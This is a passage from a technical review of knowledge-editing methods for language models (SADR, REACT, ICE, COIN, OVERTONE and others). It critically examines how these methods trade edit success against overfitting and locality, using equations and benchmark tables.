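Wang and colleagues tested whether SADR helps only because it edits more gently. Using 500 facts, they plotted edit success against specificity for SADR at different values of γ, and for plain ROME with different numbers of steps (7 to 120), learning rates (0.05 to 0.4) and weights on the essence penalty (0.1 to 5). At a given level of edit success, SADR preserved more of the other knowledge than ROME did with any of these adjustments.

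However, the ranges are a little narrow. The ROME paper's essence weight, 100, is far above the highest value tested. The learning rates go no lower than 0.05, whereas Ye and colleagues got their better results from plain MEMIT at 0.01. SADR beats the retuned versions of ROME that Wang and colleagues tried, but this doesn't show that it would beat the best-tuned version.

### Are edits possible without the extra attention?

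Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT edits work through the extra attention, rather than producing it as a side effect. On their account, an edit leaves the old fact in place and overrides it with a strong signal that later attention layers pick up. If they are right, restraining that attention could weaken the edit.

They looked for weights that all edits depend on. They made thousands of ROME edits, each producing its own edited matrix *Ŵ<sub>i</sub>*, and trained a single mask *K* of zeros and ones for all of them. The entrywise product *Ŵ<sub>i</sub>* ⊙ *K* sets some weights to zero and keeps the rest. The training loss favours a mask that makes the old answer more probable than the new one, removes at most about 10% of the weights, and keeps the output close to the original model's.

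After training on 3,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, the mask reversed 82% of 1,700 held-out edits. The figure was 79% for Llama-3.2-3B and 68% for Qwen2.5-7B, where the mask removed 15% of the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the mask also reversed 77% of edits that involved new relations. This is good evidence that the old fact usually survives an edit.

Holmov and colleagues then measured how much each module adds to the logit of the answer. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited MLP's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, and the attention layers above it also contributed far more. The mask removed most of both increases while leaving the later MLPs largely unchanged. When they kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that over-attention is necessary for an edit to succeed.

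But "over-attention" means something different here. Holmov and colleagues measure what the attention layers contribute to the answer, while Wang and colleagues measure attention weights. Suppose that a head gives the subject's state *h* a weight *w* and passes on *wVh*, where *V* is a fixed matrix. If an edit changes both the state and the weight, the head's contribution changes by

$$(w+\Delta w)\,V(h+\Delta h) - wVh \;=\; w\,V\Delta h \;+\; \Delta w\,V(h+\Delta h)$$

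The first term on the right remains even if the attention weight doesn't change, because the state now contains the new answer. Any edit made at the subject has to reach the end of the prompt through attention, so attention's contribution almost inevitably grows. SADR restrains only Δ*w*, and only above its ceiling.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, give another reason not to treat that contribution as a fault. They compared successful and failed edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B and found that middle and late attention layers were mainly responsible for promoting the new answer. The pattern held for ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning, and also for IKE, which puts the fact in the prompt and changes no weights.

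The mask in the blocking test may cut off a path that any strong signal from the edited layer would take, which would hamper ROME regardless of what attention does afterwards. The mask zeroes a tenth of the matrix that ROME edits, including 74.6% of the weights for one output dimension. On average, the edit had changed the masked weights only about a tenth as much as it changed the matrix overall. A random mask of the same size would be a useful control.

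Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test on 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. They blocked gradients through the attention weights, so the edit vectors could no longer be optimized to attract attention. About half the edits still gave the new answer a probability above 95%. In that half, the distracted-neighbour score was 40.3%, compared with 16.0% for plain ROME and 56.0% for the unedited model, and the paraphrase score fell from 100% to 91%. In the other half, efficacy fell from 98.4% to 71.4%. Plain ROME had also overfitted most on these facts, with a distracted-neighbour score of 9.0%.

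Many edits can therefore do without the extra attention, while others depend on it to some degree. This fits SADR's results quite well. Capping attention leaves the easy edits alone and still allows the hard ones some increase, but it makes answers to paraphrases less confident. Banning any increase would probably make a good share of edits fail.

Restraining all late attention would be even riskier, since it also carries true facts. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examines edited models that revert to the old answer under certain prompts, and traces this partly to specific later heads that bring the original fact to the last token.

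### REACT: a direction and a gate

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REACT*, leave the model's weights unchanged and add a vector to its hidden states while it runs, which is known as steering. One of their examples changes the maker of the Apple A5 chip from Apple to Google. REACT handles it as follows:

1. Collect 512 pairs of sentences about the chip. The two sentences in a pair are identical except that one names Apple and the other Google.
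2. Run them through the model and record the hidden states at each layer. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, reduces them to one pair of vectors per layer, *h*<sub>+</sub> and *h*<sub>−</sub>.
3. Turn that pair into a direction with a trained linear map, *r* = *W*[*h*<sub>+</sub>; *h*<sub>−</sub>] + *b*.
4. When a query comes in, change the hidden state *h* at each layer, provided that a gate is open:

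$$h' = h + \alpha\,\text{sign}(h^{T}r)\,r$$

The scalar α is learned. If it is positive, the sign term pushes the state further towards whichever side it already leans.

The gate is a classifier that Zhong and colleagues train beforehand. It takes two hidden states, one for the query alone and one for the query preceded by an instruction to accept the new fact. Two trained matrices transform these states, and the gate opens if the cosine similarity *c* of the results exceeds 0.5.

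The published loss for the gate can't be quite right. For a pair of states that differ by Δ*h*, it amounts to

$$c^2\,\|\Delta h\|^2 + 0.1\,(1-c)^2\,\|\Delta h\|^2$$

This is lowest at *c* = 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09 for every query, so a gate trained on it would stay shut. But REACT succeeds on 95.58% of CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B, so the gate evidently opens in practice, and the code presumably differs from the formula.

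Zhong and colleagues train the linear map and α on a second loss, again with weights of 1 and 0.1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_{f^*}\big(o^*\mid p(s,r)\big) + 0.1\,D_{KL}\big(P_{f^*}(x\mid p')\,\big\|\,P_f(x\mid p')\big)$$

Here *f* is the original model, *f\** the steered one and *p′* an unrelated prompt. REACT therefore includes an output constraint, and unlike ODC it covers prompts other than the edit prompt. The unrelated prompts come from CounterFact, where they typically keep the relation and change the subject, so the loss does not directly protect other facts about the edited subject, where ROME and MEMIT overfit most.

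This training happens once per model, uses CounterFact's training set, and takes about 52 GPU-hours. REACT can then handle new edits without another search.

### REACT on EVOKE

The table gives EVOKE scores in percent for REACT and two of its five baselines. GRACE stores corrections outside the weights and applies them only to queries very close to the edit prompt. It succeeds on about 1% of paraphrases, so its scores should roughly match the unedited model's. A higher EOS means less overfitting. CAP is the probability of the correct answer, and OAP is the probability of the old answer.

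| | Subject EOS | Subject CAP | Relation EOS | Prefix EOS | Multi-hop EOS | Multi-hop CAP | Multi-hop OAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | | | |
| REACT | 98.15 | 30.02 | 92.16 | 74.32 | 92.28 | 30.87 | 5.06 |
| MEMIT | 21.40 | 25.26 | 89.79 | 25.97 | 75.06 | 42.42 | 24.73 |
| GRACE | 93.01 | 56.14 | 88.77 | 69.21 | 93.31 | 32.77 | 36.47 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | | | |
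| REACT | 88.64 | 26.08 | 88.64 | 76.11 | 85.80 | 36.40 | 12.09 |
| MEMIT | 30.13 | 23.33 | 83.70 | 57.93 | 83.21 | 44.02 | 58.33 |
| GRACE | 79.26 | 36.99 | 86.86 | 70.83 | 82.90 | 36.30 | 71.00 |

REACT's EOS on subject questions is far higher than LTI's or SADR's. Failed edits don't explain the high score, since REACT with Llama succeeds on 82.17% of CounterFact paraphrases, compared with 52.3% for MEMIT.

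LTI is not among the baselines, and comparing scores across papers would be unfair to it because its tests used older models and it needs no training beyond the search for each edit. EVOKE takes much of its material from CounterFact, which REACT was trained on, so it is a less independent test than Zhong and colleagues suggest when they praise REACT's generalisation.

Zhong and colleagues may also have scored REACT on fewer questions than the baselines. EVOKE has 822 multi-hop questions, and 19 of the baselines' 20 EOS and AMS scores on them correspond to whole numbers out of 822. REACT's four scores do not, but all of them correspond to whole numbers out of 324. If so, REACT's rows are not strictly comparable with the others.

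### Can a gate replace an output constraint?

With a perfect gate, the model would answer questions unrelated to the edit exactly as before, so they would need no output constraint. REACT's gate seems to open on many such questions when they are about the edited subject. If it stayed closed, the correct answer should be about as probable as under GRACE, but on Llama its probability is 30.02%, compared with 56.14% under GRACE. The reported probability of the edit target is 0 on both models, whereas GRACE leaves it at about 13%. Steering seems to lower the probability of the correct answer as well as that of the edit target, which is wrong for these questions.

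Multi-hop questions are harder for any gate. The answer depends on the new fact, so the gate should open and apply the edit, but *o\** is still the wrong answer, and opening the gate does not determine the right one. REACT greatly reduces the old answer's probability, to 5.06% on Llama compared with GRACE's 36.47%, but does not raise the correct answer's. MEMIT overfits, yet it gives the correct answer a higher probability on both models.

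Zhong and colleagues varied the number of sentence pairs and replaced principal component analysis with random selection, but they did not remove the gate or the KL term, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Running REACT with the gate always open, and again with the KL term's weight at zero, would separate them.

MEGA, the steering method that Cao and colleagues built on their findings about attention, is the closest thing to a gate without an output constraint. It learns a map from the hidden states of the old fact to those of the new one, with no penalty on the model's output, and applies the map when a query is close enough to the edit. On CounterFact, it preserved 87% to 89% of unrelated answers. On other questions about the same subject, from 120 edits in RippleEdits, it scored 32% with GPT-2 XL and 33% with Llama-2-7B, compared with 27% and 53% for plain ROME. A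 question about Microsoft's headquarters is close to one about its founder by most measures of distance, so this kind of gate is likely to open for both.

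## ICE and COIN: matching the output of a model that has the fact in context

Context distillation trains a model to answer as if a given text were in its prompt. LTI's ODC is a small case of this, covering one prompt and one next token. Other researchers apply the idea to fine-tuning, where the losses act directly on the weights without a prior search for a target vector. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, proposed Consistent In-Context Editing (ICE), which constrains only the model's output. COIN (2026) also constrains what one layer returns for general text. Removing COIN's losses one at a time provides a second test of whether the two kinds of constraint depend on each other.

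### Why a model's own samples add nothing

Ordinary fine-tuning compares the model's output with a one-hot distribution, which puts all the probability on *o\**. The KL divergence from this target is the edited-fact loss, −log *P*(*o\** | *p*). Qi and colleagues attribute overfitting to the one-hot target, because the loss reaches its minimum only when the model gives *o\** a probability of 1, and an edit has hardly any other training data to counteract this.

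A softer target seems easy to get. One could let the model continue the sentence after "Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" and train it on the new answer plus its own continuation *y*. Observation 1 of the paper shows that this changes nothing, because the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(o^*\mid p) + D_{KL}\big(P_\theta(y\mid p,o^*)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(y\mid p,o^*)\big)$$

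The second part compares a distribution with itself, so its value and gradient are both zero. Sampling therefore adds noise to the training without moving the model in any consistent direction. Qi and colleagues conclude that the model needs outside information, which they supply as context.

The argument holds only if the samples come from the current model. If they come from the unedited model, the second part becomes nonzero once the weights change, and it then constrains the continuation to stay near its original form without needing any context.

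### A reference that moves

ICE puts a statement of the new fact, *c*, in front of the prompt, and GPT-4 writes five such statements per edit. Training is meant to produce a model that gives the same output with and without *c*. At each step, ICE samples five short continuations from the current model with *c* in the prompt, holds them fixed, and trains the model to produce them without *c*. If ICE did not hold the samples fixed, gradient descent could also lower the loss by teaching the model to ignore *c*.

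At the next step, ICE draws new samples from the updated weights, so its reference changes throughout training. LTI records its reference once, from the unedited model. Qi and colleagues chose a changing reference because the unedited model may not follow the context. Any such failure stays in LTI's reference for the whole search, whereas the fine-tuning loss gradually improves ICE's reference.

The drawback is that ICE's loss doesn't tie the model to its state before the edit. Any model whose output doesn't depend on *c* meets the condition, including one that has collapsed into repeating a single phrase. To keep the model close to its original state, ICE instead caps the change in each weight at 0.0005.

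ICE also applies its constraint in a different place. Written out for a single step, with θ<sub>s</sub> for the current weights, the loss in the main experiments is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(o^*\mid p) + D_{KL}\big(P_{\theta_s}(y\mid c,p,o^*)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(y\mid p,o^*)\big)$$

The divergence covers only the text after the new answer. The target for the answer is still one-hot, although Qi and colleagues present ICE as a replacement for the one-hot target, so nothing stops the probability of "Steve Jobs" from approaching 1. ODC applies at exactly that position. ICE also puts the two distributions in the opposite order from LTI.

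### What ICE gains over fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues tested ICE on Llama-2-7B-chat with four datasets. The closest baseline is FT-M, which fine-tunes the same five MLP layers on the answer with ordinary cross-entropy. Portability here includes rephrased questions as well as ones that require reasoning. Fluency measures the variety of word pairs and triples in the output.

| | ROME | MEMIT | FT-L | FT-M | ICE |
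|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ZsRE** | | | | | |
| Edit success, % | 96.66 | 95.61 | 43.60 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Portability, % | 52.90 | 52.73 | 43.90 | 54.47 | 55.52 |
| Locality, % | 26.61 | 24.79 | 51.38 | 53.84 | 56.97 |
| Fluency | 573 | 563 | 561 | 580 | 563 |
| **WikiData (false facts)** | | | | | |
| Edit success, % | 98.68 | 98.13 | 36.13 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Portability, % | 42.45 | 44.16 | 29.37 | 72.39 | 73.49 |
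| Locality, % | 21.13 | 19.48 | 38.37 | 40.76 | 45.88 |
| Fluency | 585 | 576 | 567 | 587 | 583 |

Most of ICE's advantage over ROME and MEMIT comes from fine-tuning, since FT-M has it too. Compared with FT-M, ICE gains about one point of portability and three to five points of locality, but its fluency is slightly lower. Qi and colleagues note that the fluency measure misses repetition and nonsense, so they also report perplexity, which is high when the original model assigns a text low probability. ICE does much better than FT-M on their version of perplexity, scoring 15.5 on ZsRE compared with 27.3 for FT-M, where lower is better.

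The gain in portability is sensitive to the training settings. The paper's ablations vary the sampling temperature, sample length, weight on the ICE loss and kind of reference. On these two datasets, every setting except the main one scores below FT-M on portability. All of them score above FT-M on locality, so the locality gain is much more robust, although the cap on weight changes may account for part of it.

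The main setting is also strange, because its results match those in the temperature ablation for a temperature of 100. Temperature divides the model's logits before softmax, so at 100 a token that is normally 22,000 times as likely as another becomes only about 1.1 times as likely. Unless the code restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, the continuations are close to random, and the model learns little about the context-guided distribution. At a temperature of 1, where the samples follow that distribution, ICE has a portability of 53.56% on ZsRE and 69.72% on WikiData, and edit success drops to 95.47% on ZsRE.

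Qi and colleagues also tested ICE with a fixed reference and without the context:

| Reference | Context | ZsRE portability | ZsRE locality | WikiData portability | WikiData locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Yes | 55.52 | 56.97 | 73.49 | 45.88 |
| Moving | No | 45.95 | 55.40 | 67.34 | 44.42 |
| Fixed | Yes | 53.27 | 62.90 | 70.14 | 50.05 |
| Fixed | No | 53.84 | 65.64 | 69.93 | 55.12 |

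Holding the reference fixed improves locality by 4 to 11 points. Locality is best when the edited model matches the unedited model without any context, which is the constraint that Observation 1 leaves open. With a fixed reference, adding the context barely changes portability and lowers locality by 3 to 5 points. The context adds little because it repeats what is already in the prompt: the constraint applies after the new answer, when the prompt already reads "Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs".

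These results support LTI's choice of a fixed reference. They are weaker evidence about its use of context, because LTI makes its comparison before the new answer appears.

According to Observation 1, the moving reference without context should amount to plain fine-tuning, but its portability on ZsRE is 8.5 points below FT-M's. The temperature probably explains this too, since samples drawn at temperature 100 no longer come from the model's own distribution and the second part of the loss isn't zero.

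On GPT-2 XL, FT-M beats ICE on portability in all three datasets that measure it, for example by 42.08% to 39.78% on the false WikiData facts. Qi and colleagues expected smaller gains from ICE on this model because it is worse at using its context, a weakness that also limits LTI. When they applied edits to Llama-2 one after another, ICE kept installing new facts while ROME and MEMIT deteriorated, but they checked each fact only right after its own edit. They did not measure how often the edited model gives the new answer to questions where that answer is wrong, so ICE's effect on this form of editing overfit is unknown.

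### Facts that depend on the sentences before them

Corrections often come as a paragraph, with no obvious subject, relation and object. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to predict such paragraphs token by token, then asked them about each fact. The later a fact came in the paragraph, the worse the models recalled it. ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, fell by up to 56% from the first facts to the last.

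Zhou and colleagues call the cause "context reliance." Suppose a paragraph opens with Messi's date of birth and later mentions that he won the 2022 World Cup. During training, the date of birth is always in context when the model predicts the World Cup win, so the model may come to need it as a cue. To test this, they put the sentences that preceded each fact in front of the question about it, after checking that those sentences didn't contain the answer. The probability of the correct answer recovered almost completely, even for facts late in the paragraph, so the edit had stored the facts, but the model couldn't reliably recall them from the question alone.

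They also prove that a single gradient step can cause this in a simplified one-layer model. Attention falls on just two tokens, one relevant to the fact and one incidental. If both get equal attention, a step of size η = 0.8 gives these scores:

| | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both tokens present | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Incidental token missing | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The step ties the new answer to the sum of the two tokens, so removing one of them weakens that answer. The old answer is tied only to the relevant token and gets stronger when the other token is removed. Zhou and colleagues call context reliance an inherent consequence of gradient descent, which is too strong. In this example, the effect appears only for a step size η between 0.5 and 1, and a larger step would make the new answer win in both cases. In a real model, though, the decline was the same after 10, 20 or 30 training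 steps, and among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, it was steeper in the larger ones.

Two simple remedies failed. Training on separate sentences helped a little with late facts but harmed early ones, perhaps because it separated pronouns such as "he" from the names they referred to. Paraphrasing the paragraph lowered recall of facts throughout it. Paraphrasing had also failed as a remedy for editing overfit, possibly because in both cases it changes the wording but leaves a misleading cue in place.

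### COIN's two losses

COIN (for "context-independent") adds two terms to ordinary next-token training. The first, the context alignment loss, compares the model's prediction from the whole text so far with its prediction from only the last *k* tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{align} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} D_{KL}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\big)$$

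The window *k* is 5 tokens for instruction-tuned models and 10 for the others. The full text has the same role as the statement of the new fact in ICE, and the reference again comes from the model being edited. Unlike ICE's formula, COIN's holds neither prediction fixed, so training can also pull the full-text prediction towards the short-window one.

Such a short window could itself cause overfitting. In one test paragraph, the French actress Blanchette Brunoy "began her acting career in the 1930s". The five words before the date, "her acting career in the", contain no name, so the alignment loss trains the model to predict "1930s" after them, whoever the actress is. EVOKE's relation specificity task would detect this. Zhou and colleagues did not run it, although Mengqi Zhang and Xiaotian Ye, who led the work on EVOKE, co-authored COIN.

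The second term, the knowledge consistency loss, works inside the network. COIN edits the MLP weights of one layer, and this loss discourages changes to what the layer returns for ordinary text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cons} = \big\|(W-W_0)\,K_0K_0^{T}\big\|_F^2$$

Here *W*<sub>0</sub> holds the original weights and *K*<sub>0</sub> contains up to 100,000 key vectors from Wikipedia, the same kind of statistic that ROME and MEMIT use. The most direct penalty would be ‖(*W* − *W*<sub>0</sub>)*K*<sub>0</sub>‖², the squared change in the layer's outputs. Zhou and colleagues describe their version as equivalent but cheaper, which isn't quite right. Let *u<sub>i</sub>* be the directions in which the keys vary and λ<sub>i</sub> the strength of each (the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of *K*<sub>0</sub>*K*<sub>0</sub>ᵀ). The two penalties are then

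$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,\|(W-W_0)u_i\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i \lambda_i^2\,\|(W-W_0)u_i\|^2$$

If ordinary text uses one direction 100 times as strongly as another, the direct penalty weights a change in that direction 100 times as heavily. COIN's penalty weights it 10,000 times as heavily, so changes in rarely used directions add very little to it. Squaring also exaggerates differences in scale between models, which may be why the weight on this loss is 0.5 for Llama and 0.0003 for Qwen.

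COIN constrains representations differently from LTI's SRC, which holds the subject's hidden state near a reference during the edit prompt. COIN's loss concerns average text and has no term for the subject, so it does little to protect what the model knows about Brunoy.

### Does either loss need the other?

ROUGE fell by 41.8% from the first facts to the last with plain fine-tuning, and by 22.9% with COIN. To see where the gains came from, Zhou and colleagues removed each loss in turn. The table gives the ROUGE F1 score, which balances how much of the correct answer appears in the output against how much of the output is correct. The first column shows results for sentence completion, and AKEW and UnKEBench are sets of paragraphs with questions.

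| | AKEW, completion | AKEW, questions | UnKEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | |
| Neither loss (fine-tuning) | 51.75 | 42.76 | 36.00 |
| Alignment only | 58.63 | 42.46 | 39.22 |
| Consistency only | 51.83 | 44.96 | 40.72 |
| Both | 60.21 | 46.97 | 44.48 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| Neither loss (fine-tuning) | 45.88 | 43.43 | 30.98 |
| Alignment only | 53.88 | 42.63 | 33.04 |
| Consistency only | 46.39 | 45.36 | 32.72 |
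| Both | 52.53 | 47.51 | 35.25 |

In LTI, the constraint on hidden states did little without the output constraint. In COIN, by contrast, the consistency loss alone improves on fine-tuning by two to five points on both sets of questions, though hardly at all on completions. On the AKEW questions, the dependence is reversed, since alignment slightly lowers the score by itself but raises it by about two points when added to the consistency loss.

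Part of the consistency loss's benefit may come simply from shorter answers. Without it, Qwen's completions contain more of the correct words (78.45% with the alignment loss alone, compared with 64.65% with both losses), but also more words that don't belong. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between learning new knowledge and keeping existing abilities.

COIN therefore shows that internal constraints don't always need an output constraint. But it is weak evidence about SRC, because the losses differ and the test measures recall of the edited text. An edited model could score well on that test and still give the new answer to every question about the subject.

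COIN's result on multi-hop questions has a similar weakness. On the MQuAKE dataset, the new answer is more probable than the old one for 75.89% of questions after a COIN edit, compared with 71.66% after fine-tuning and 42.01% after ROME. But the fine-tuned model's output matched the correct answer only 5.63% of the time.

### Distilling from a news story

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) uses context distillation on a much larger scale. One of its edits makes a fictional Robert Sterling the head of McDonald's. Gemini 3 writes a short news story about the appointment, and the model to be edited generates dozens of questions that depend on it, such as what slogan Sterling's company uses. The unedited model answers these with the story in its prompt. A copy then learns to give the same answers, usually without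 seeing the story, by minimising the KL divergence from the unedited model's output.

The reference is fixed, as in LTI, but it covers whole answers to many prompts. For many of the questions, including the one about the slogan, the new fact is only an intermediate step, and "Robert Sterling" would be a wrong answer. Neither LTI nor ICE trains on such questions. The method takes about 0.6 GPU-hours per fact for Qwen3-32B on FictBio, a set of 38 edits that mostly involve invented people.

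Two of their baselines compare hard and soft targets fairly directly. Both use the same reworded questions about the new fact, but one trains on the answer with cross-entropy and the other distils from the model that has the story in context. On FictBio, with Llama-3.1-70B answering directly, cross-entropy cut locality from 97.1% to 20.1%, while distillation left it at 94.6%. On Qwen3-32B the gap was about three points (88.4% against 91.7%), so the benefit of distillation varies a lot between models.

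Gao and colleagues also reran ICE and measured a locality of 63.0% on Llama and 87.5% on Qwen. They seem to have generated all of ICE's samples before training, which removes the moving reference, so the rerun tests ICE's loss more than it tests the full method.

The wording of the context also matters. When the stories were replaced with bare statements of fact, Qwen's written reasoning often treated the new fact as fictional or hypothetical. A copy trained to imitate that reasoning learned the doubt along with the fact. Even with the paper's own method, edit success on FictBio fell from 100% to 10.5%. LTI's reference prompt begins with "Imagine that", which could also make the fact seem hypothetical, but LTI copies only a single next-token distribution, so there is less room for doubt to appear.

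Distillation does not always preserve unrelated knowledge. One baseline trained Qwen3-32B on direct questions about the new fact and had it copy the reasoning as well as the answers. The model's locality on FictBio fell from 97.0% to 85.5%. All scores below come from tests in which the model reasoned before answering.

| Training questions | What the copy imitates | Edit success | Locality | Portability |
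|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answers | 98.2 | 95.2 | 92.0 |
| Direct | Reasoning and answers | 100 | 85.5 | 44.4 |
| Direct, plus neighbouring facts | Reasoning and answers | 100 | 90.1 | 44.6 |
| Multi-step | Answers | 98.2 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Multi-step | Reasoning and answers | 100 | 92.2 | 89.8 |

Gao and colleagues' method, with multi-step questions, loses only 1.6 to 4.8 points in the same test. Losses are larger on MQuAKE's false facts, where their method falls from 96.5% to 87.1% when it imitates the reasoning, and the direct-question baseline falls to 70.8%.

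To improve the weak baseline, they added 60 questions per fact about neighbouring knowledge, such as which river flows through London after an edit about Britain's head of state. They trained on the unedited model's answers to these questions, using cross-entropy with a weight of 0.3. Locality rose to 90.1%, recovering 4.6 of the 11.5 lost points, and edit success did not fall. The added questions closely resemble those in the locality test, so the gain on less similar knowledge may be smaller. The extra questions protected some old facts but didn't help the model reason with the new one, and portability stayed below 45%.

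## OVERTONE and ENCORE: limiting how probable the new answer becomes

Context distillation works only as well as the model follows its prompt. OVERTONE and ENCORE, both from 2025, avoid this weakness because neither needs a model with the new fact in its prompt. They act directly on the edited-fact loss, so that training stops raising the probability of the new answer once it is high enough. OVERTONE applies this stopping rule to each token of the answer separately, while ENCORE applies it to the whole search and also limits how much the edited weights grow over thousands of edits.

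### Heterogeneous token overfitting

A new answer often has several tokens, and some are much harder to learn than others. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, use an edit about the US president as an example. Once the model has produced "Donald", it hardly needs training to continue with "Trump". When they measured the loss on each token before editing, only some tokens, such as the first, had a high loss. The edited-fact loss adds up all of them:

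$$\mathcal{L}_{edit} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid p, y_{<i})$$

Each token's loss term keeps falling until the token's probability reaches 1, so gradient descent keeps raising the probability of "Trump" while the model is still learning "Donald". Liu and colleagues call this heterogeneous token overfitting. They count a token as overfitted once the edited model gives it a higher probability than the unedited model gave its own most likely output. By the time half the tokens had passed that point, the gap between these two probabilities varied widely from token to token.

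They also tracked the loss on test questions while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. The loss on rephrased questions fell during training. On questions that require reasoning from the new fact, the loss on the correct answer fell at first, then rose, and ended well above its starting value.

The curve is good evidence that training goes on for too long, but weaker evidence that uneven learning across tokens is the cause, since a single-token answer or general damage to the model could produce the same curve. In the same paper, LoRA edits to Llama-2-7B leave locality at only 30% on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset.

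### A separate target for each token

OVERTONE replaces the one-hot target with one that it recomputes for every token at every training step:

1. **Filter.** Take the current model's logits and discard every token that falls *nσ* or more below the highest, where σ is the standard deviation of the logits and *n* is 0.5 or 1. Softmax over the remaining tokens gives a distribution *f*. The filter is meant to remove noise from the many unlikely tokens.
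2. **Mix.** Combine *f* with the one-hot target for the new token, *t* = λδ + (1 − λ)*f*. The experiments use λ = 0.1, so 90% of the mixture comes from the model itself.
3. **Check.** Use the mixture only if the new token comes first in it. Otherwise keep the one-hot target. Early in training, the model still favours the old answer, and the mixture would teach it back.
4. **Stop.** Minimise max(*D<sub>KL</sub>*(*t* ‖ *P*), ε), where *P* is the model's full distribution. Once the divergence is below ε, the loss is constant and the token no longer affects the gradient.

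Suppose an edit moves Microsoft's headquarters to San Luis Obispo, and treat each word as one token. The probabilities here are invented. With *n* = 0.5 and σ = 2, the filter keeps tokens that are more than 37% as likely as the top one. With ε = 0.05, one training step might look like this:

| New token | Model's prediction | After the filter | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San | Redmond 60%, Seattle 25%, San 5% | Redmond 71%, Seattle 29% | San 100% | 3.00 |
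| Luis | Luis 45%, Francisco 40% | Luis 53%, Francisco 47% | Luis 58%, Francisco 42% | 0.17 |
| Obispo | Obispo 97% | Obispo 100% | Obispo 100% | 0.03 (stopped) |

The mixture would give "San" only 10%, less than "Redmond", so OVERTONE uses the full one-hot target for that token. "Obispo" is already below the threshold, so it gets no further push. For "Luis", the target is 58% instead of 100%. Ordinary cross-entropy would push the logit of "Francisco" down with a strength of 0.40, but OVERTONE pushes it up with a strength of 0.02.

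How confident the model becomes before a token stops is easier to see if the loss is split. Write *M* for the total probability that the model gives to the tokens that pass the filter. Then

$$D_{KL}(t\,\|\,P) = -\log M + D_{KL}(t\,\|\,f)$$

With λ = 0.1, the last term is only 0.005 when the new token has half of the filtered probability. Training on a token therefore stops once the tokens that pass the filter hold about 95% of the probability in total. For example, it could stop with "Luis" at 52% and "Francisco" at 44%. If no other token is a likely alternative, training stops when the new token reaches 95%, which is also where ROME's search typically stops. For FT-M, Liu and colleagues set ε to 0.01, which raises OVERTONE's threshold to 99%. OVERTONE therefore holds the new token to a low probability only when the model still gives a plausible alternative substantial probability.

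### What OVERTONE gains

Liu and colleagues added OVERTONE to FT-M, LoRA, MELO and WISE. The last two store edits in additional parameters and use a gate to control when the edits are applied. Each cell gives the ZsRE score in percent, first without OVERTONE and then with it.

| | Paraphrase | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | | | |
| FT-M | 99.33 → 96.80 | 54.32 → 57.08 | 93.01 → 96.54 |
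| LoRA | 100.00 → 94.31 | 23.34 → 61.16 | 30.44 → 87.20 |
| MELO | 96.77 → 93.31 | 27.11 → 50.36 | 92.35 → 97.20 |
| WISE | 70.86 → 76.09 | 54.57 → 54.17 | 100.00 → 100.00 |
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | |
| FT-M | 99.75 → 99.75 | 40.43 → 48.63 | 79.43 → 94.78 |
| LoRA | 100.00 → 98.50 | 26.55 → 51.57 | 38.85 → 93.13 |
| MELO | 96.84 → 95.77 | 39.63 → 43.08 | 98.80 → 98.80 |
| WISE | 51.29 → 62.34 | 49.27 → 47.54 | 100.00 → 100.00 |

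OVERTONE helps most where the original method performed worst. LoRA goes from nearly unusable to competitive, while WISE loses a little portability on both models. WISE's better paraphrase scores are hard to attribute to the new loss, because Liu and colleagues also lowered WISE's gating thresholds when they used OVERTONE. They write that the methods outperform ROME when combined with OVERTONE. This is true in many of their tests, but not for ZsRE on Llama-3-8B, where ROME has a portability of 58.12% and the best average score.

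On false WikiData facts, OVERTONE mainly improves locality. Adding it to LoRA on Llama-2-7B raises locality from 9.99% to 57.85%, but portability only from 71.92% to 73.96%. Performance on two-step questions from MQuAKE improves more clearly, by five to nine points in all four combinations of model and fine-tuning method. After 100 edits in a row on ZsRE, LoRA retains 0.67% of them without OVERTONE and 62.23% with it.

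The ablations, for LoRA on Llama-2-7B, show how much the parts depend on each other:

| Version | Paraphrase | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 100.00 | 23.34 | 30.44 |
| No stop (ε = 0) | 99.75 | 26.60 | 41.08 |
| Mixture uses the unedited model | 97.67 | 36.32 | 51.57 |
| Mixture always used | 86.51 | 57.92 | 90.08 |
| No filter | 83.93 | 58.20 | 90.36 |
| Full OVERTONE | 94.31 | 61.16 | 87.20 |

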